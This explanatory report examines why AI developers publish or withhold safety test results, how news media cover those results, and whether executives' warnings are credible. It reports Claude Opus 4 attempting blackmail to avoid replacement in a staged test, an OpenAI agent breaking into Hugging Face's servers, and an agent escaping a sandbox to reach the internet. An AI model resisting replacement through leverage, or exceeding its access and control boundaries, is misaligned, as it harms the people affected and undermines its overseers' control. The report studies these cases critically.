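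In Dye's model, chance decides whether a company has a result, but a real company can choose not to test. This complicates the case for a public record. When q, the chance that a company has no result, is 25%, a company without one gets an estimate of 1/3. A company that tests can publish a good score and hide a bad one, so before it sees the score it can expect an estimate of 5/9 on average. The freedom to hide bad scores therefore makes testing more attractive. With a complete public record, a company that tests can expect 1/2 on average, the same estimate outsiders would give a company that has not tested. It could then decide to skip the test even if the cost of testing is small. A record works better if companies have a duty to test, or if readers treat an untested product as a bad sign.

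Staff may also avoid writing down what they find. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) argues that, without documentation rules and outside scrutiny, developers in safety-critical fields have an incentive to suppress records of danger. It cites legal advice warning companies that an engineer's email about a design fault may later be used against them, and notes that companies have sometimes lost in court because of such records.

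Wan and colleagues suggest that companies disclose less about risks than about capabilities partly because reporting risks could bring lawsuits, while good capability scores help sell the product. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) describes a similar problem in cyber insurance, where companies bury the findings of investigations to avoid creating evidence of negligence. Rivals can also learn from what a company publishes. Dye called this kind of information proprietary because disclosing it could change a company's future earnings. He excluded it from his 1985 paper, but included it in *Proprietary and Nonproprietary Disclosures* (1986), where he tried to explain why managers disclose selectively.

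Economists treat lawsuits and lost business as a cost of disclosure, c. As Smith explains in *Disclosure and Financial Markets Lecture 8*, a company then publishes its score only if it is at least c higher than the estimate people would make if the company stayed silent. If scores are uniformly distributed from 0 and companies withhold those below a threshold T, that estimate is T/2, so T − c = T/2 and T = 2c. If publishing costs a company the equivalent of 0.1 on the scale, it withholds every score below 0.2. A public record of tests would not change this, because the company withholds these scores even when everyone knows it has one.

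Smith thinks that costs are the more likely explanation when managers obviously have the information, and that Dye's account fits cases such as drug trials, whose results arrive at unpredictable times. Both explanations apply to frontier developers. Outsiders can be fairly sure that OpenAI has biology results at a major launch, but rarely know what it has tested between launches.

### Whether harsh coverage teaches silence

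When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it published a 120-page system card, and headlines said that the model "will scheme" and had "resorted to blackmail" in a test. Fortune (2025) praised the company's openness and asked whether the backlash would discourage others from being as open. In *Claude 4 You*, Zvi Mowshowitz quoted David Manheim's analogy: if only one car company publicly counted the people its cars killed or injured, it would look extremely unsafe, although it would have the clearest incentive to reduce the number. *Unmitigated?* similarly concludes that companies gain little credit for disclosing AI risks and may invite criticism.

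After OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in, Timothy Laseter, who teaches at the University of Virginia's business school, made a similar argument about regulation. He said the worst outcome would be for companies to hide vulnerabilities because they feared that reporting them would automatically bring punishment or a shutdown (Buie-Moltz, 2026, *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Shows Why Rapid Disclosure Matters for AI Governance*).

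Recent models of the media's role in AI do not settle why companies publish some results and withhold others. In *Can Media Act as a Soft Regulator of Safe AI Development?* (2025), companies decide whether to pay the extra cost of building a safe product, and the media tell users what the companies chose. *Media and responsible AI governance* (2025) adds regulators, along with commentators who must decide whether to pay for a proper investigation of a developer's claims. Companies in both models choose how carefully to build, not which results to publish, so the models cannot show whether fear of coverage leads companies to withhold results. *When Life Gives You AI, Will You Turn It Into A Market* (2026) comes closer with an experiment on markets for AI systems that compares partial with full disclosure, but the level of disclosure is a condition set for the market rather than a company's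 choice.

The theory of disclosure costs is more useful here, because harsh coverage works like any other cost of publishing. Its effect depends on how much worse a candid company fares than a silent one. If coverage penalizes publishing and silence by 0.1 each, the penalties cancel out and unraveling resumes. Manheim's car company suffers because nobody draws conclusions about its competitors. A journalist who reports an alarming test result could reduce the penalty for candour, without softening the story, by also asking which rivals ran a similar test and what they published.

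There is little evidence that bad coverage has silenced companies. Anthropic went on to publish longer and, in some respects, more alarming documents. In September 2026, after months of bad news about its models, OpenAI promised to disclose incidents even when they had harmed nobody, according to Khaleej Times' *OpenAI reveals six new cases of AI misbehaviour, vows transparency* (2026). Managers in other industries also publish more bad news than the simple models predict. Smith suggests that they want a reputation for candour or fear lawsuits over late disclosure. *Random Disclosure Costs* (2026) offers another explanation, that the cost of disclosure varies in ways outsiders cannot predict. But Anthropic and OpenAI are under constant scrutiny, so their behaviour is weak evidence of how companies that publish almost nothing would act.

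Not everyone thinks companies deserve credit for candour. Common Dreams' *Calls for Guardrails Grow as OpenAI Discloses 'Unprecedented' Autonomous Cyber Attack* quotes David Krueger, founder of the advocacy group Evitable, who said of OpenAI's disclosure, "Let's not celebrate them for telling us about it." Krueger wanted the company to stop endangering people. When a company controls whether a failure becomes known, any penalty for the failure also penalises admitting it. Going easy on companies that confess would encourage confession but weaken their reason to prevent the failure.

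When disclosure is compulsory, a company cannot avoid bad coverage by keeping quiet, so it has to reduce the risk instead. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026) gives the example of American mines, where injuries fell after operators had to include their safety records in financial filings. According to *When Life Gives You AI*, makers of healthier foods tend to label them voluntarily and other makers often do not, while compulsory labels reveal the bad attributes and change what people buy.

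A duty to publish also makes a company's silence easier to interpret. *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026) reported a complaint by the Midas Project, a watchdog group, that OpenAI had committed to publishing risk assessments, including on loss of control, and had not done so. The group could object to the missing documents without guessing what they would have contained.

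Compulsory disclosure can still miss the risks that matter most to the public. The share of S&P 500 companies naming AI as a material risk in their annual reports rose from 12% in 2023 to 72% in 2025, but *Whose Risks Count?* notes that risks to investors are not necessarily risks to the people AI systems affect. A company also cannot publish the result of a test it never ran, so Laseter's warning still partly applies even under a strict law. Participants in a workshop described in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) suggested safe harbours, meaning legal protection for those who reveal a danger before a remedy exists. This could make companies less afraid of looking for problems, provided it covers reporting and does not excuse the harm itself.

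## How company announcements become news

Most people who hear about an AI safety test do so through a news story, often one written on the day the company announced the result. What they learn depends on what the reporter could find out in those few hours and whether anyone followed up later.

### From the company's post to the reader

Companies in many industries brief selected reporters before an announcement under an embargo, an agreement not to publish until a set time. This gives reporters time to read the documents and call people who might disagree, but the company chooses which reporters get that time. The practice may be declining in AI. According to *Ship Cadence Is the New Marketing*, an Everything PR News article for publicists, AI companies now release models, price changes and safety updates continuously, and the morning embargo has disappeared along with the annual launch.

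A reporter without advance access sees the system card when everyone else does. A 200-page card takes nearly seven hours to read at two minutes a page. In Straight Arrow's *AI is evolving faster than the news can tell you what's happening*, Marisa Porto, who teaches journalism at the University of North Carolina, says that newsrooms dislike old news and that even a day's delay can hurt a story. So the first stories have to rely mainly on the company's summary.

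Other outlets then cover the announcement too. Charlie Warzel, a technology writer at The Atlantic, describes a "swarming effect" in which journalists see a subject all over their social media feeds and conclude that the whole world is discussing it. A reader who opens three news sites after a launch is likely to find much the same story on each.

The early coverage of ChatGPT fits these impressions, which come from people who know the work rather than from counts. OpenAI released the chatbot on 30 November 2022. *How the media is covering ChatGPT* (Columbia Journalism Review, 2023) reports that online coverage only took off in January and February 2023, around the time BuzzFeed, Microsoft and Google announced their own chatbot plans. Subramaniam Vincent, who directs a journalism ethics programme at Santa Clara University, told the magazine that companies' claims about what the technology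 would do tended to lead the coverage.

Porto thinks the biggest gap in coverage comes after the launch. Reporters seldom go back to ask whether a product worked or what harm it did, because by the time anyone could answer, another product has arrived. As a result, errors in reported safety claims go uncorrected. Any reporter who copied the 2% hallucination rate for Astra from OpenAI's launch page published a figure that the company abandoned the next day.

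Financial pressure partly explains how company announcements become news. Paris Martineau, then a reporter at The Information, blamed the breathless coverage of 2023 on falling advertising revenue, smaller newsrooms and the need to attract search traffic. Porto made the same complaint three years later, adding that platforms such as Google and Meta influence which stories people see. *AI Hype in Journalism* (Dodds, Mine and colleagues, 2026) traces hype to the habits of journalism and digital platforms as well as to the promises of technology executives.

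Expertise is also scarce. In The Objective's *Should journalism have an industry-wide ethics policy for covering artificial intelligence?* (2026), Cade Metz recalls that he was essentially the only person at The New York Times covering AI when ChatGPT appeared. He says it has since become part of everyone's beat, so many of the people now writing about AI used to cover other subjects. Radhika Rajkumar, an editor at ZDNet, says that a reporter who does not understand how a product works has no basis for judging a publicist's statement about it.

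Even an expert reporter usually lacks access to the test questions and to the versions of the model that company staff tested. But some of the most useful checks don't require that access. Forlini noticed the change in Astra's hallucination rate by using public web pages. Any reporter could ask a company how many questions a test contained, or what score would have changed its conclusion. Asking takes only a few emails and some familiarity with the documents, so a lack of time and expertise probably explains more of the missing scrutiny than secrecy does.

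Reporters disagree about how much to trust the people they interview. Jasmine Sun, who covers AI for The Atlantic and in her own newsletter, wants journalists to take executives' beliefs seriously. She thinks Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, means it when he predicts huge job losses, though he may be wrong. Ed Zitron, a writer and podcaster who also works in public relations, replies that AI companies have an incentive to mislead and that the best reporting finds out what is behind the marketing.

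The dispute over executives' motives matters less for a safety test than for a forecast about jobs. An executive's motives don't determine whether they report a test correctly, so a reporter needs to establish whether the published evidence supports the conclusion.

Sun and Metz also disagree about where reporters should live. Sun says too few are based in San Francisco, near the companies, and compares this to covering the White House from California. Metz, who lives near the companies, thinks reporters in Silicon Valley miss how differently people elsewhere see the technology. Living nearby helps a reporter find staff who will explain a test, but makes it harder to find people who owe the company nothing.

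### What studies of the coverage have found

The best-known early attempt to measure how far AI companies lead the news dates from 2018. According to the Reuters Institute's *UK media coverage of artificial intelligence dominated by industry, and industry sources*, a team led by J. Scott Brennen analysed eight months of reporting in six mainstream British outlets. Nearly 60% of the articles focused on new industry products, announcements and initiatives, and 12% mentioned Elon Musk. A third relied on industry sources, mostly chief executives and other senior managers. That was nearly twice as many as relied on academics and six times as many as relied on government.

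Nielsen, the institute's former director, describes that last result differently in *How news coverage, often uncritical, helps build up the AI hype*, where 33% is industry's share of the individual sources in the coverage, not its share of the articles. Industry was the largest of the groups compared by either measure. Nielsen also cites Canadian research that found very few critical voices, and a review of 30 studies that found mostly positive coverage with an economic slant.

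Barakat's *Selective Perspectives* found that 67% of the people quoted in The New York Times's AI coverage worked in commercial technology and 6% worked for civil society organisations. The newspaper tended to call people inside the industry "experts" and academics "outside experts", and it often presented the academics as sceptics regardless of what they had said. Barakat also objects to stories built around a hero and a villain, such as Anthropic against OpenAI. Roth (2026), in *Corporate Media Covers AI as a Contest of Elites*, makes a similar complaint about coverage of Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI.

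*Disappointment or hype?* (Vicsek, Feher and Nguyen, 2026) examined the tone of AI coverage in 208 articles published in The New York Times, The Washington Post and The Wall Street Journal between July 2021 and June 2022. Three graduate students recorded the benefits, costs and sources in each article. The coverage was mostly cautious and dealt more with present uses than with grand visions of the future. It was more positive when the only people discussing an AI tool were its developers or sellers.

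João Magalhães of the University of Manchester and Rik Smit of the University of Groningen also found less hype than critics had assumed. They examined coverage in The New York Times, the Dutch newspaper De Volkskrant and Brazil's Folha de S.Paulo from June 2020 to September 2023. According to the University of Manchester's *Less hype, more drama*, the newspapers were fascinated by ChatGPT but also reported conflicts between governments, companies, experts and citizens. They repeatedly assumed that AI would transform society whatever anyone did, though nobody knew how. Magalhães argues that this assumption still served technology companies, because it left little room for people who wanted to resist the technology altogether.

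North American newspapers stress the dangers of AI more than papers elsewhere, but they are also more negative about most subjects. In *The Many Morals of AI*, Piper and Pearman (2026) used two language models to identify the tone and implied lesson of 12,924 English-language articles published between January 2022 and September 2024 by 12 news organisations in North America, China, India and the Middle East. About 8,900 of the articles were mainly about AI, and the other 4,000 contained the search terms but had a different subject.

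Piper and Pearman estimated a 33.1% chance that a North American article about AI was negative, against 12.8% to 14.7% in the other regions. The North American figure for comparison articles on other subjects was higher, at 40.8%. North American AI stories were also 15.1 percentage points more likely to carry a cautionary lesson than those elsewhere, but the gap shrank to 5 points once the researchers allowed for tone. They warn that this does not prove a cause. The two language models agreed only moderately on which lessons were most common.

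The studies reach different conclusions partly because they cover different years and outlets and partly because they measure different things. Brennen and Barakat examined who supplied the news, while the others examined its tone. A story can depend entirely on a company and still be alarming, especially a story about a safety test, where the company itself supplies the bad news. Alarming coverage therefore doesn't prove that reporters checked what the company told them. Vicsek and colleagues come closest to studying source and tone together, and their result suggests that interviewing one person with no stake in the product would be a modest remedy.

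### Which risks reach the news

Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos conducted two studies that looked only at news coverage of AI's harms. For one of them, *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (2025), they collected English-language articles published between January 2022 and October 2024. They used GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, to find 16,312 articles from 27 countries that reported negative effects of AI and to sort those effects into categories.

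Of the articles, 50.6% mentioned societal risks such as job losses and political deception, and 32.9% mentioned legal and rights-related risks such as privacy and discrimination. Existential risks, which include loss of control over AI and human extinction, appeared in 7.2%, and environmental risks in 1.9%. The order was nearly the same across regions. Societal risks appeared in 55.6% of African articles and 43% of Middle Eastern ones, with Europe, North America and Asia in between. European and Middle Eastern outlets mentioned existential risks most often, in about 9% of articles.

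*Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025) applied a different set of categories to 12,385 articles from six countries. The table covers four of the risks and shows the share of each country's articles that mentioned each one. An article could mention several.

| Country | Social, economic and environmental harm | Malicious use | Discrimination and toxic content | Misinformation |
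|---|---|---|---|---|
| South Africa | 44.6% | 32.5% | 24.2% | 18.9% |
| United States | 37.3% | 31.1% | 20.2% | 19.5% |
| United Kingdom | 36.8% | 38.0% | 21.2% | 18.4% |
| Australia | 34.5% | 38.6% | 20.5% | 21.9% |
| India | 28.9% | 34.5% | 15.5% | 16.4% |
| Israel | 25.1% | 34.9% | 25.9% | 15.4% |

The category closest to safety testing covers failures and limitations of AI systems. Israel had the highest share, at 21.4%, followed by the United States at 20%. But the category is broad, and in the United States it included left-leaning outlets' stories about chatbots with weak guardrails and right-leaning outlets' stories about machines that might wipe out humanity.

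American outlets on the right mentioned malicious use in 43.1% of their articles, the highest share of any political group. Much of that coverage concerned AI that promotes left-wing views, while outlets on the left worried about AI that spreads far-right views. The right and centre-right also differed, with social, economic and environmental harm appearing in 25.7% of articles from the right and 40.2% from the centre-right. In the 27-country study, right-leaning outlets also mentioned existential risk more often than left-leaning ones (9.1% compared with 6.8%).

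That last finding may no longer hold. On 14 September 2026 President Trump dismissed calls for an AI slowdown as a hoax, and several Fox News hosts compared the warnings to alarm about climate change and Covid, according to National Memo's *Right-Wing Media Mock AI Concerns By Citing Climate 'Alarmism' And COVID 'Hysteria'*. The article quotes selected remarks by opponents and doesn't measure coverage, but it shows how quickly a partisan pattern can become obsolete. PsyPost's *Liberal media outlets display a higher aversion to artificial intelligence* describes an older study that found liberal outlets more negative about AI overall. Both results could be true, since an outlet can dislike AI for reasons unrelated to extinction.

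The researchers could not collect most of the articles they had identified, often because of paywalls, so some of the newspapers that do the most expensive reporting are probably under-represented in the figures. In the 27-country study, GPT-4o was so inaccurate on many categories that the team reported only six of the twelve, leaving out the one for system failures. The model did much better in the six-country study, where its labels closely matched those of human readers on a sample of 300.

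Content studies also do not show whether a story is true. They can count the articles that quote an executive, but they do not show whether the reporter tested the executive's claim first, which articles editors turned down, or what readers believed afterwards. None of these samples extends beyond October 2024, so they cannot settle the argument about coverage in 2026, when *Lazy Journalism At The 'End Of The World'* (Bode, 2026) accused the American press of telling the public that conscious software was about to kill everyone.

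### Setting a headline beside its source

Judging a news story's accuracy requires comparing it with the document behind it. Kapoor and Narayanan, in *Eighteen pitfalls to beware of in AI journalism*, did this for more than 50 articles from five publications and listed the recurring errors. Some articles compared AI with human minds or illustrated software with pictures of robots. Others repeated publicists' phrases, treated a company's researchers as neutral experts, gave accuracy figures without explaining them, or mentioned limitations only in the final paragraphs.

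In September 2019, CNN reported that AI might be as effective as medical specialists at diagnosing disease. The study behind the story found that fewer than 1% of the papers on such tools followed robust reporting practices, which an expert quoted at the end of the article called the real message.

Kapoor and Narayanan focused mostly on articles that made AI look more useful than it is. Their method also works on stories that make AI look frightening, such as the May 2025 stories whose headlines said that Claude Opus 4 had "resorted to blackmail" in a test. Anthropic's system card for the model describes what happened.

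Anthropic's staff had the model play an assistant at a fictional company and gave it emails implying that the company would soon replace it with another AI system, and that the engineer responsible for the replacement was having an affair. They also instructed it to consider the long-term consequences of its actions for its goals. They did not ask it to blackmail anyone, but they designed the scenario so that its only options were blackmail or accepting its replacement.

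In Anthropic's testing, Claude Opus 4 attempted blackmail in 84% of runs even when the emails it was given said that the system replacing it shared its values, and more often when they suggested that the new system did not. When the model had more options, it strongly preferred milder ones, such as emailing pleas to the people in charge.

The headline was therefore accurate, and the behaviour was not a one-off. But the 84% is the rate in one scenario that Anthropic had designed to draw out extreme behaviour. It does not measure how likely a chatbot is to threaten an office worker, though a reader could easily think it does. A headline such as "AI model usually chose blackmail over replacement in staged test" would have been just as short and much clearer. It would still have been bad news for Anthropic, because a well-behaved model would have accepted replacement every time.

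A staged test shows that a model can behave in a certain way under certain conditions, so reporters shouldn't dismiss a result just because the test was artificial. Car crash tests are staged too, and their results are still meaningful. To find out how often the test conditions arise in ordinary use, a reporter would need other evidence, most of which the company holds.

In their 2022 checklist, Kapoor and Narayanan warned journalists against describing AI systems as acting without human supervision. That was sensible advice about the exam software and teaching tools in their examples, but it is now outdated. AI agents carry out long tasks on their own, and in July 2026 one of OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face's servers. Leaving out the model's actions would make such an event harder to understand. Reporters can describe what an agent did without claiming to know what it wanted, and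 should still say who gave it the task and the tools.

Most journalists seem to distinguish between describing AI as doing things and crediting it with a mind. *Generative AI, large language models, and their agentic framing in news media* covers 18,032 articles published by 15 outlets between 2022 and 2024. Of those that were mainly about language models, 45.5% presented the technology as doing things, but only 8.8% also credited it with a mind. Some articles in this smaller group did so to mock the technology, for example by calling chatbots bullshitters.

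How often an AI failure happens is harder to report than the setting in which it happened. *Profitable Panic*, a newsletter essay from autumn 2026, compares coverage of AI incidents to coverage of plane crashes, where every rare disaster makes the news and the many uneventful days do not. The comparison is only partly fair, because a reporter covering a crash can look up how many flights landed safely, but no public record shows how many times developers have run their agents without incident. Journalists who want to put an AI failure in proportion have to ask the company for the total number of runs, and should tell readers if it refuses.

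### Financial ties

News organisations also do business with the AI companies they cover. *Publisher AI Licensing Deals* (Everything PR News, 2026) listed more than 40 deals between publishers and AI companies by late November 2026. It puts the largest reported licensing deal, between OpenAI and News Corp, the owner of The Wall Street Journal, at more than $250 million over five years. Press Gazette reports another News Corp agreement, with Meta, worth up to $50 million a year. Such deals typically let AI companies use a publisher's articles to answer users' questions, and often give publishers AI tools for their own products.

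OpenAI had about 20 agreements covering more than 160 outlets when it signed a deal with the news site Axios, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI partners with Axios in latest media deal*. The journalism professor Jeff Jarvis called OpenAI's payments to news outlets "pure lobbying" meant to head off copyright lawsuits. OpenAI also decides which outlets to pay, and CJR's *Licensing deals, litigation raise raft of familiar questions* notes that a leaked company presentation referred to "high-quality" partners without making clear how OpenAI judged quality.

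Other publishers have sued AI companies. The New York Times leads around a dozen claims against OpenAI, the first filed in late 2023, and CNN has joined about five others in suing the AI search company Perplexity. A publisher that is suing has a financial interest in readers thinking badly of AI companies, just as one with a licence has an interest in the partnership going well. To be consistent, critics who suspect reporters of going easy on their employer's partner should also suspect reporters of being too harsh on a company their employer is suing.

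AI companies also give money to journalism. OpenAI renewed a $5 million commitment to local news in July 2026, according to Axios' *OpenAI renews $5M bet on local news* (2026). Newsrooms in the programme have built AI tools for fundraising, translation and data analysis. The Pulitzer Center, a nonprofit that supports journalism, says that technology companies have often concentrated such programmes in regions where they faced the most pressure from regulators. That pattern would suggest a political motive for giving, though it offers little evidence of what the recipients later wrote.

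Foundations with views about AI also pay for reporting. The Tarbell Center for AI Journalism places fellows in newsrooms, and its donors have included Open Philanthropy, a foundation that also funded research on the dangers of AI. *The Case for Journalism on AI* argues that good journalism can help the public and decision-makers steer AI away from endangering people. It was posted on a forum for effective altruism, a movement that tries to direct charity to where it does the most good. Donors who accept this argument want the companies scrutinized, but they also have opinions about which dangers deserve scrutiny.

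In April 2026 OpenAI bought TBPN, a media company that produces a daily technology talk show. Simo (2026) praised the show's "strong editorial instincts" in the announcement, *OpenAI acquires TBPN*. The show had an eleven-person team, about 70,000 viewers an episode and roughly $5 million in advertising revenue in 2025, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI decides the best way to fight critical AI coverage*. OpenAI promised that the hosts would keep control of their guests and content.

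According to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Buys Tech Talk Show TBPN in Rare Move Into Media* (2026), TBPN now reports to Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, and will help with the company's marketing. The show is also closing its advertising business, which leaves it more dependent on its owner. Axios' *OpenAI acquires tech talk show TBPN* (2026) reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said he did not expect the hosts to go any easier on the company. The Decoder replied that no outlet is independent if it answers to a company's communications chief. The historian Margaret O'Mara told NPR correspondent Bond (2026) that such outlets advance their owners' goals, but that audiences may take them less seriously if they look like a company mouthpiece.

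There is no good evidence yet that any of these arrangements has changed how journalists cover AI safety. Nobody appears to have published a comparison of outlets with and without deals, and the large content studies end when many of the deals were new or had not been signed. Axios, an OpenAI partner, bluntly told its readers that OpenAI was buying TBPN partly to shape public conversation about AI, but one example can't show that coverage across the industry is unaffected.

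A proper study of whether deals with AI companies influence coverage would follow the same outlets before and after they signed, alongside similar outlets that had no such deal. It could count how often stories about a safety claim quoted someone independent of the company or reported a limitation stated in the system card. It would still miss the most likely form of influence, which is an editor's decision not to pursue a story. TBPN would be easier to study, because its old episodes show how the hosts treated OpenAI before the company owned the show.

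## When companies warn about their own products

Many of the people who know most about the dangers of frontier AI work for the companies that sell it. They see test results that outsiders can't, but they often own shares whose value depends on the technology being powerful, so reporters who quote their warnings are quoting experts with an interest in the subject.

### The slowdown calls of September 2026

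On 12 September 2026, in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive called for AI companies to slow down (Amodei, 2026). He wrote that AI had begun to speed up the development of its own successors, a process called recursive self-improvement, and might advance faster than people's ability to control it. He also feared that agents like those that attacked Hugging Face, but more capable, could do catastrophic damage.

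Amodei proposed that companies give outside evaluators the same continuous access as employees, that companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, and that governments try to coordinate with authoritarian states. Anthropic immediately committed to giving evaluators this access. Amodei did not propose to stop training models.

Dario Amodei's main rivals quickly agreed with him. Elon Musk wrote "Dario is right", and Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would admit evaluators on the same terms, according to Yeni Şafak's *Top AI leaders back Amodei's call to slow frontier development*. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind also supported the plan.

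The idea of a slowdown had been circulating for months. Fortune (2026) reported that in July more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies, including Amodei, asked the US government to help build the tools for a slowdown in case one became necessary. After the Hugging Face break-in, Altman said that companies might have to pace development, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Amodei's essay came days after Jacob Coxon, who had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic, quit the industry in protest, according to The Times of Israel's *Anthropic boss urges AI slowdown, in call echoed by rivals*.

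In ABC News' *Anthropic and OpenAI sound the alarm on AI safety* (2026), Garance Burke of the Associated Press asked what the two companies stood to gain. She pointed to the November midterm elections and to the stock market listings from which the companies and their investors hoped to profit. Experts and former government evaluators told her that the companies seemed to want public favour and a say in their own rules. Anthropic replied that it had been calling for regulation for several years, and OpenAI said it had recently paused training of its most advanced models. Anthropic's reply doesn't settle the matter, since a company can profit from a position it has held for years. OpenAI's reply is more useful because it cites something the company gave up.

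### The case that warnings are marketing

The historian of technology Lee Vinsel coined the word "criti-hype" in 2021 for criticism that feeds on hype and adds to it. He was complaining about critics who accepted promoters' claims about a technology and turned the promises into fears. Sceptics now apply the idea to the promoters. An executive who says a product might soon take over the internet is also telling investors it is extraordinarily powerful.

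Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, makes one of the more careful versions of the case, because he does not accuse Amodei of lying. He thinks Amodei's concern is genuine but comes second to commercial ambition. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares and telling investors about a potential $30 trillion market, and in Karpf's view Amodei was not worried enough to delay the sale. Karpf also objects that each of Amodei's proposals would benefit Anthropic. If the government requires every developer to adopt testing and auditing practices that Anthropic already has, its competitors bear most of the cost.

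Some people in China made the same objection on their country's behalf. In *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, Alberto writes that the Global Times, a Chinese newspaper, called the plan an attempt to preserve American dominance through "regulatory monopolies".

Sarah Shoker, who used to lead OpenAI's geopolitics team, told Burke that talk of existential risk also distracts from harms that are already happening. Her best example is military AI, which she said is already being used to kill people. The story also lists hacking by AI agents among the subjects companies would rather avoid. That fits Amodei's essay less well, because he gave the Hugging Face attack as one of his two reasons for slowing down and mentioned similar incidents at Anthropic.

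If the warnings are marketing, it is hard to see why a company would choose them. It could promote a powerful model by promising cures for diseases, without telling customers that its engineers might lose control of it. Warnings also create legal trouble. When four advocacy groups sued Anthropic, OpenAI and three other companies on 12 November, they quoted the companies' leaders on the dangers, according to the Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic Accused of Recklessness as it Goes Public*. But a company may accept these drawbacks if a reputation for responsibility helps it recruit staff, reassure regulators and win contracts, so a weaker form of the marketing theory is still plausible.

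### People who warned without a product to sell

Concern about AI catastrophe is older than the companies that now express it. In 2000, fifteen years before OpenAI was founded, Eliezer Yudkowsky co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies the danger. Many academics who share the concern hold no stake in an AI company. Marketing therefore can't explain where the idea came from, though it may explain why a company repeats it at a given moment.

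Freethink's *Media has a blind spot when covering the AI panic* urges journalists to question these outsiders too, asking who they are, which ideas shaped their warnings and who funds their work. A small group of wealthy donors funded hundreds of organisations concerned with existential risk. The article also quotes Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, boasting that its ideas had heavily influenced the leaders of at least four of the five biggest AI companies. An executive and an independent campaigner may therefore agree because they learned the argument in the same place. The argument may still be right, but a reporter who quotes both has less independent support for it than it seems.

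The incidents of 2026 support the companies' warnings better than anyone's credentials do. Between July and September, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google each acknowledged that their AI systems had broken into other organisations' systems, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*. Hugging Face had detected the intrusion into its own systems a week before OpenAI announced it, so OpenAI could not have invented the episode for publicity. The break-ins show that AI agents already cause harm nobody asked for. They don't show how soon anything worse might happen, and a sceptic can still blame careless engineering rather than an uncontrollable technology.

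A warning can also be both self-serving and true. A fire-alarm manufacturer benefits when people fear fires, but fires are still dangerous. Fortune (2026) described an earlier Amodei essay as both a very long marketing message and an impassioned call to action, but did not think this made him insincere. Anthropic happened to be selling what he believed the world needed.

Critics who agree that companies don't act on their warnings can draw opposite conclusions. Karpf sees the mismatch as a reason to trust the company less to write regulation. Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, thinks the danger is real and the conduct reckless. In *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals* (2026), posted under the username So8res, he argued that anyone who takes on the job of building superintelligence has an even greater duty to change the circumstances that seem to make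 it necessary. A reporter can't tell from hypocrisy alone whether a company is exaggerating the danger or underreacting to it, and has to examine the warning itself.

### Testing a warning

Four questions help, and none of them requires reading an executive's mind:

- Does the warning cost the company anything?
- Is it specific enough to turn out wrong?
- Does the company lobby for what it says is needed?
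- Do people outside the company confirm it?

Amodei's September essay involves a moderate sacrifice for Anthropic. Letting evaluators in exposes the company to embarrassment, but it could end the arrangement, and its share sale went ahead in November and raised $81 billion. On 30 November, eleven days after trading began, Amodei announced that Anthropic would delay training its latest model by at least six weeks. This is a real sacrifice if the model would otherwise have been ready to train, which outsiders can't check without the original schedule. Amodei also wrote that a coordinated slowdown would give companies time "without sacrificing commercial advantage", so the larger plan is meant to require little sacrifice from the companies already in front.

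OpenAI had made a clearer sacrifice in September. After an agent reached the internet from a sandbox, the company paused training with tools on its most capable models and abandoned the model involved, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI sandbox failure allows AI agent to gain internet access*. However, stopping training because a sandbox has failed may only be the minimum.

In his September essay, Amodei worried that within 6 to 12 months, so between March and September 2027, a swarm of agents could be capable of taking over the entire internet by infecting computers and controlling them remotely, with damage of perhaps hundreds of billions of dollars. The warning has a date, but the words "could be capable" make it hard to check. If no attack happens, the agents may have lacked the skill, or safeguards may have stopped them. A reporter could ask him now which test result would show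 that agents had reached that level, and then ask for the result in a year.

According to the Future of Life Institute (2025), a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, Amodei warned Congress in 2023 that AI could enable the creation of biological weapons within two to three years. That period has ended, but nobody can say confidently whether the forecast came true, because Anthropic still can't be sure whether its most capable models could help people make known biological weapons. The forecast was still far more useful than the one-sentence statement on extinction risk that Amodei and Altman signed that year, which set no date and committed nobody to do anything.

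Lobbying is harder to judge, because a company can support regulation and still object to a badly written bill. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), the essay Anthropic's chief executive published with the training delay, proposes laws that would require risk assessments, testing and embedded evaluators, and limit the speed of recursive self-improvement. Critics say Anthropic has worked to weaken bills in California and New York. Reporters can check whether the company's lobbying matches the essay's principles by comparing them with the amendments its lobbyists requested and with Anthropic's own draft bill, which leaked in October.

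Outsiders confirm part of the warning. Hugging Face detected the attack, and METR investigated it and published its findings in August. The prediction about the internet has no comparable outside support, and much of the evidence that AI is speeding up AI research comes from the companies themselves. Endorsements by Altman, Musk and Hassabis add little, because the three men have similar commercial interests and sources of information. The essay is therefore good evidence that current agents can defeat their developers' controls, but weak evidence about when this will become catastrophic.

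### The Center for AI Safety's statement on Anthropic

On 18 November 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit, organised *The MisAnthropic Statement*, a public attack on the company's reputation. The statement said that Anthropic warns about recursive self-improvement "yet races to build it first". It accused the company of using "safety branding" to attract investors, employees and the public while weakening its safety pledges and lobbying for regulation that serves its own interests. It concluded that Anthropic "is not a safe AI company".

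At least 80 prominent people had signed the petition by the first day, according to The National's *Anthropic IPO not worth 'risking lives of loved ones', petitioners say* (2026), and the number later passed 1,000. The signatories included the Turing Award winner Judea Pearl, the psychologist Steven Pinker and Thomas Wolf, a co-founder of Hugging Face. Campaigners for a pause in AI development signed alongside Guillaume Verdon, who wants AI built as fast as possible.

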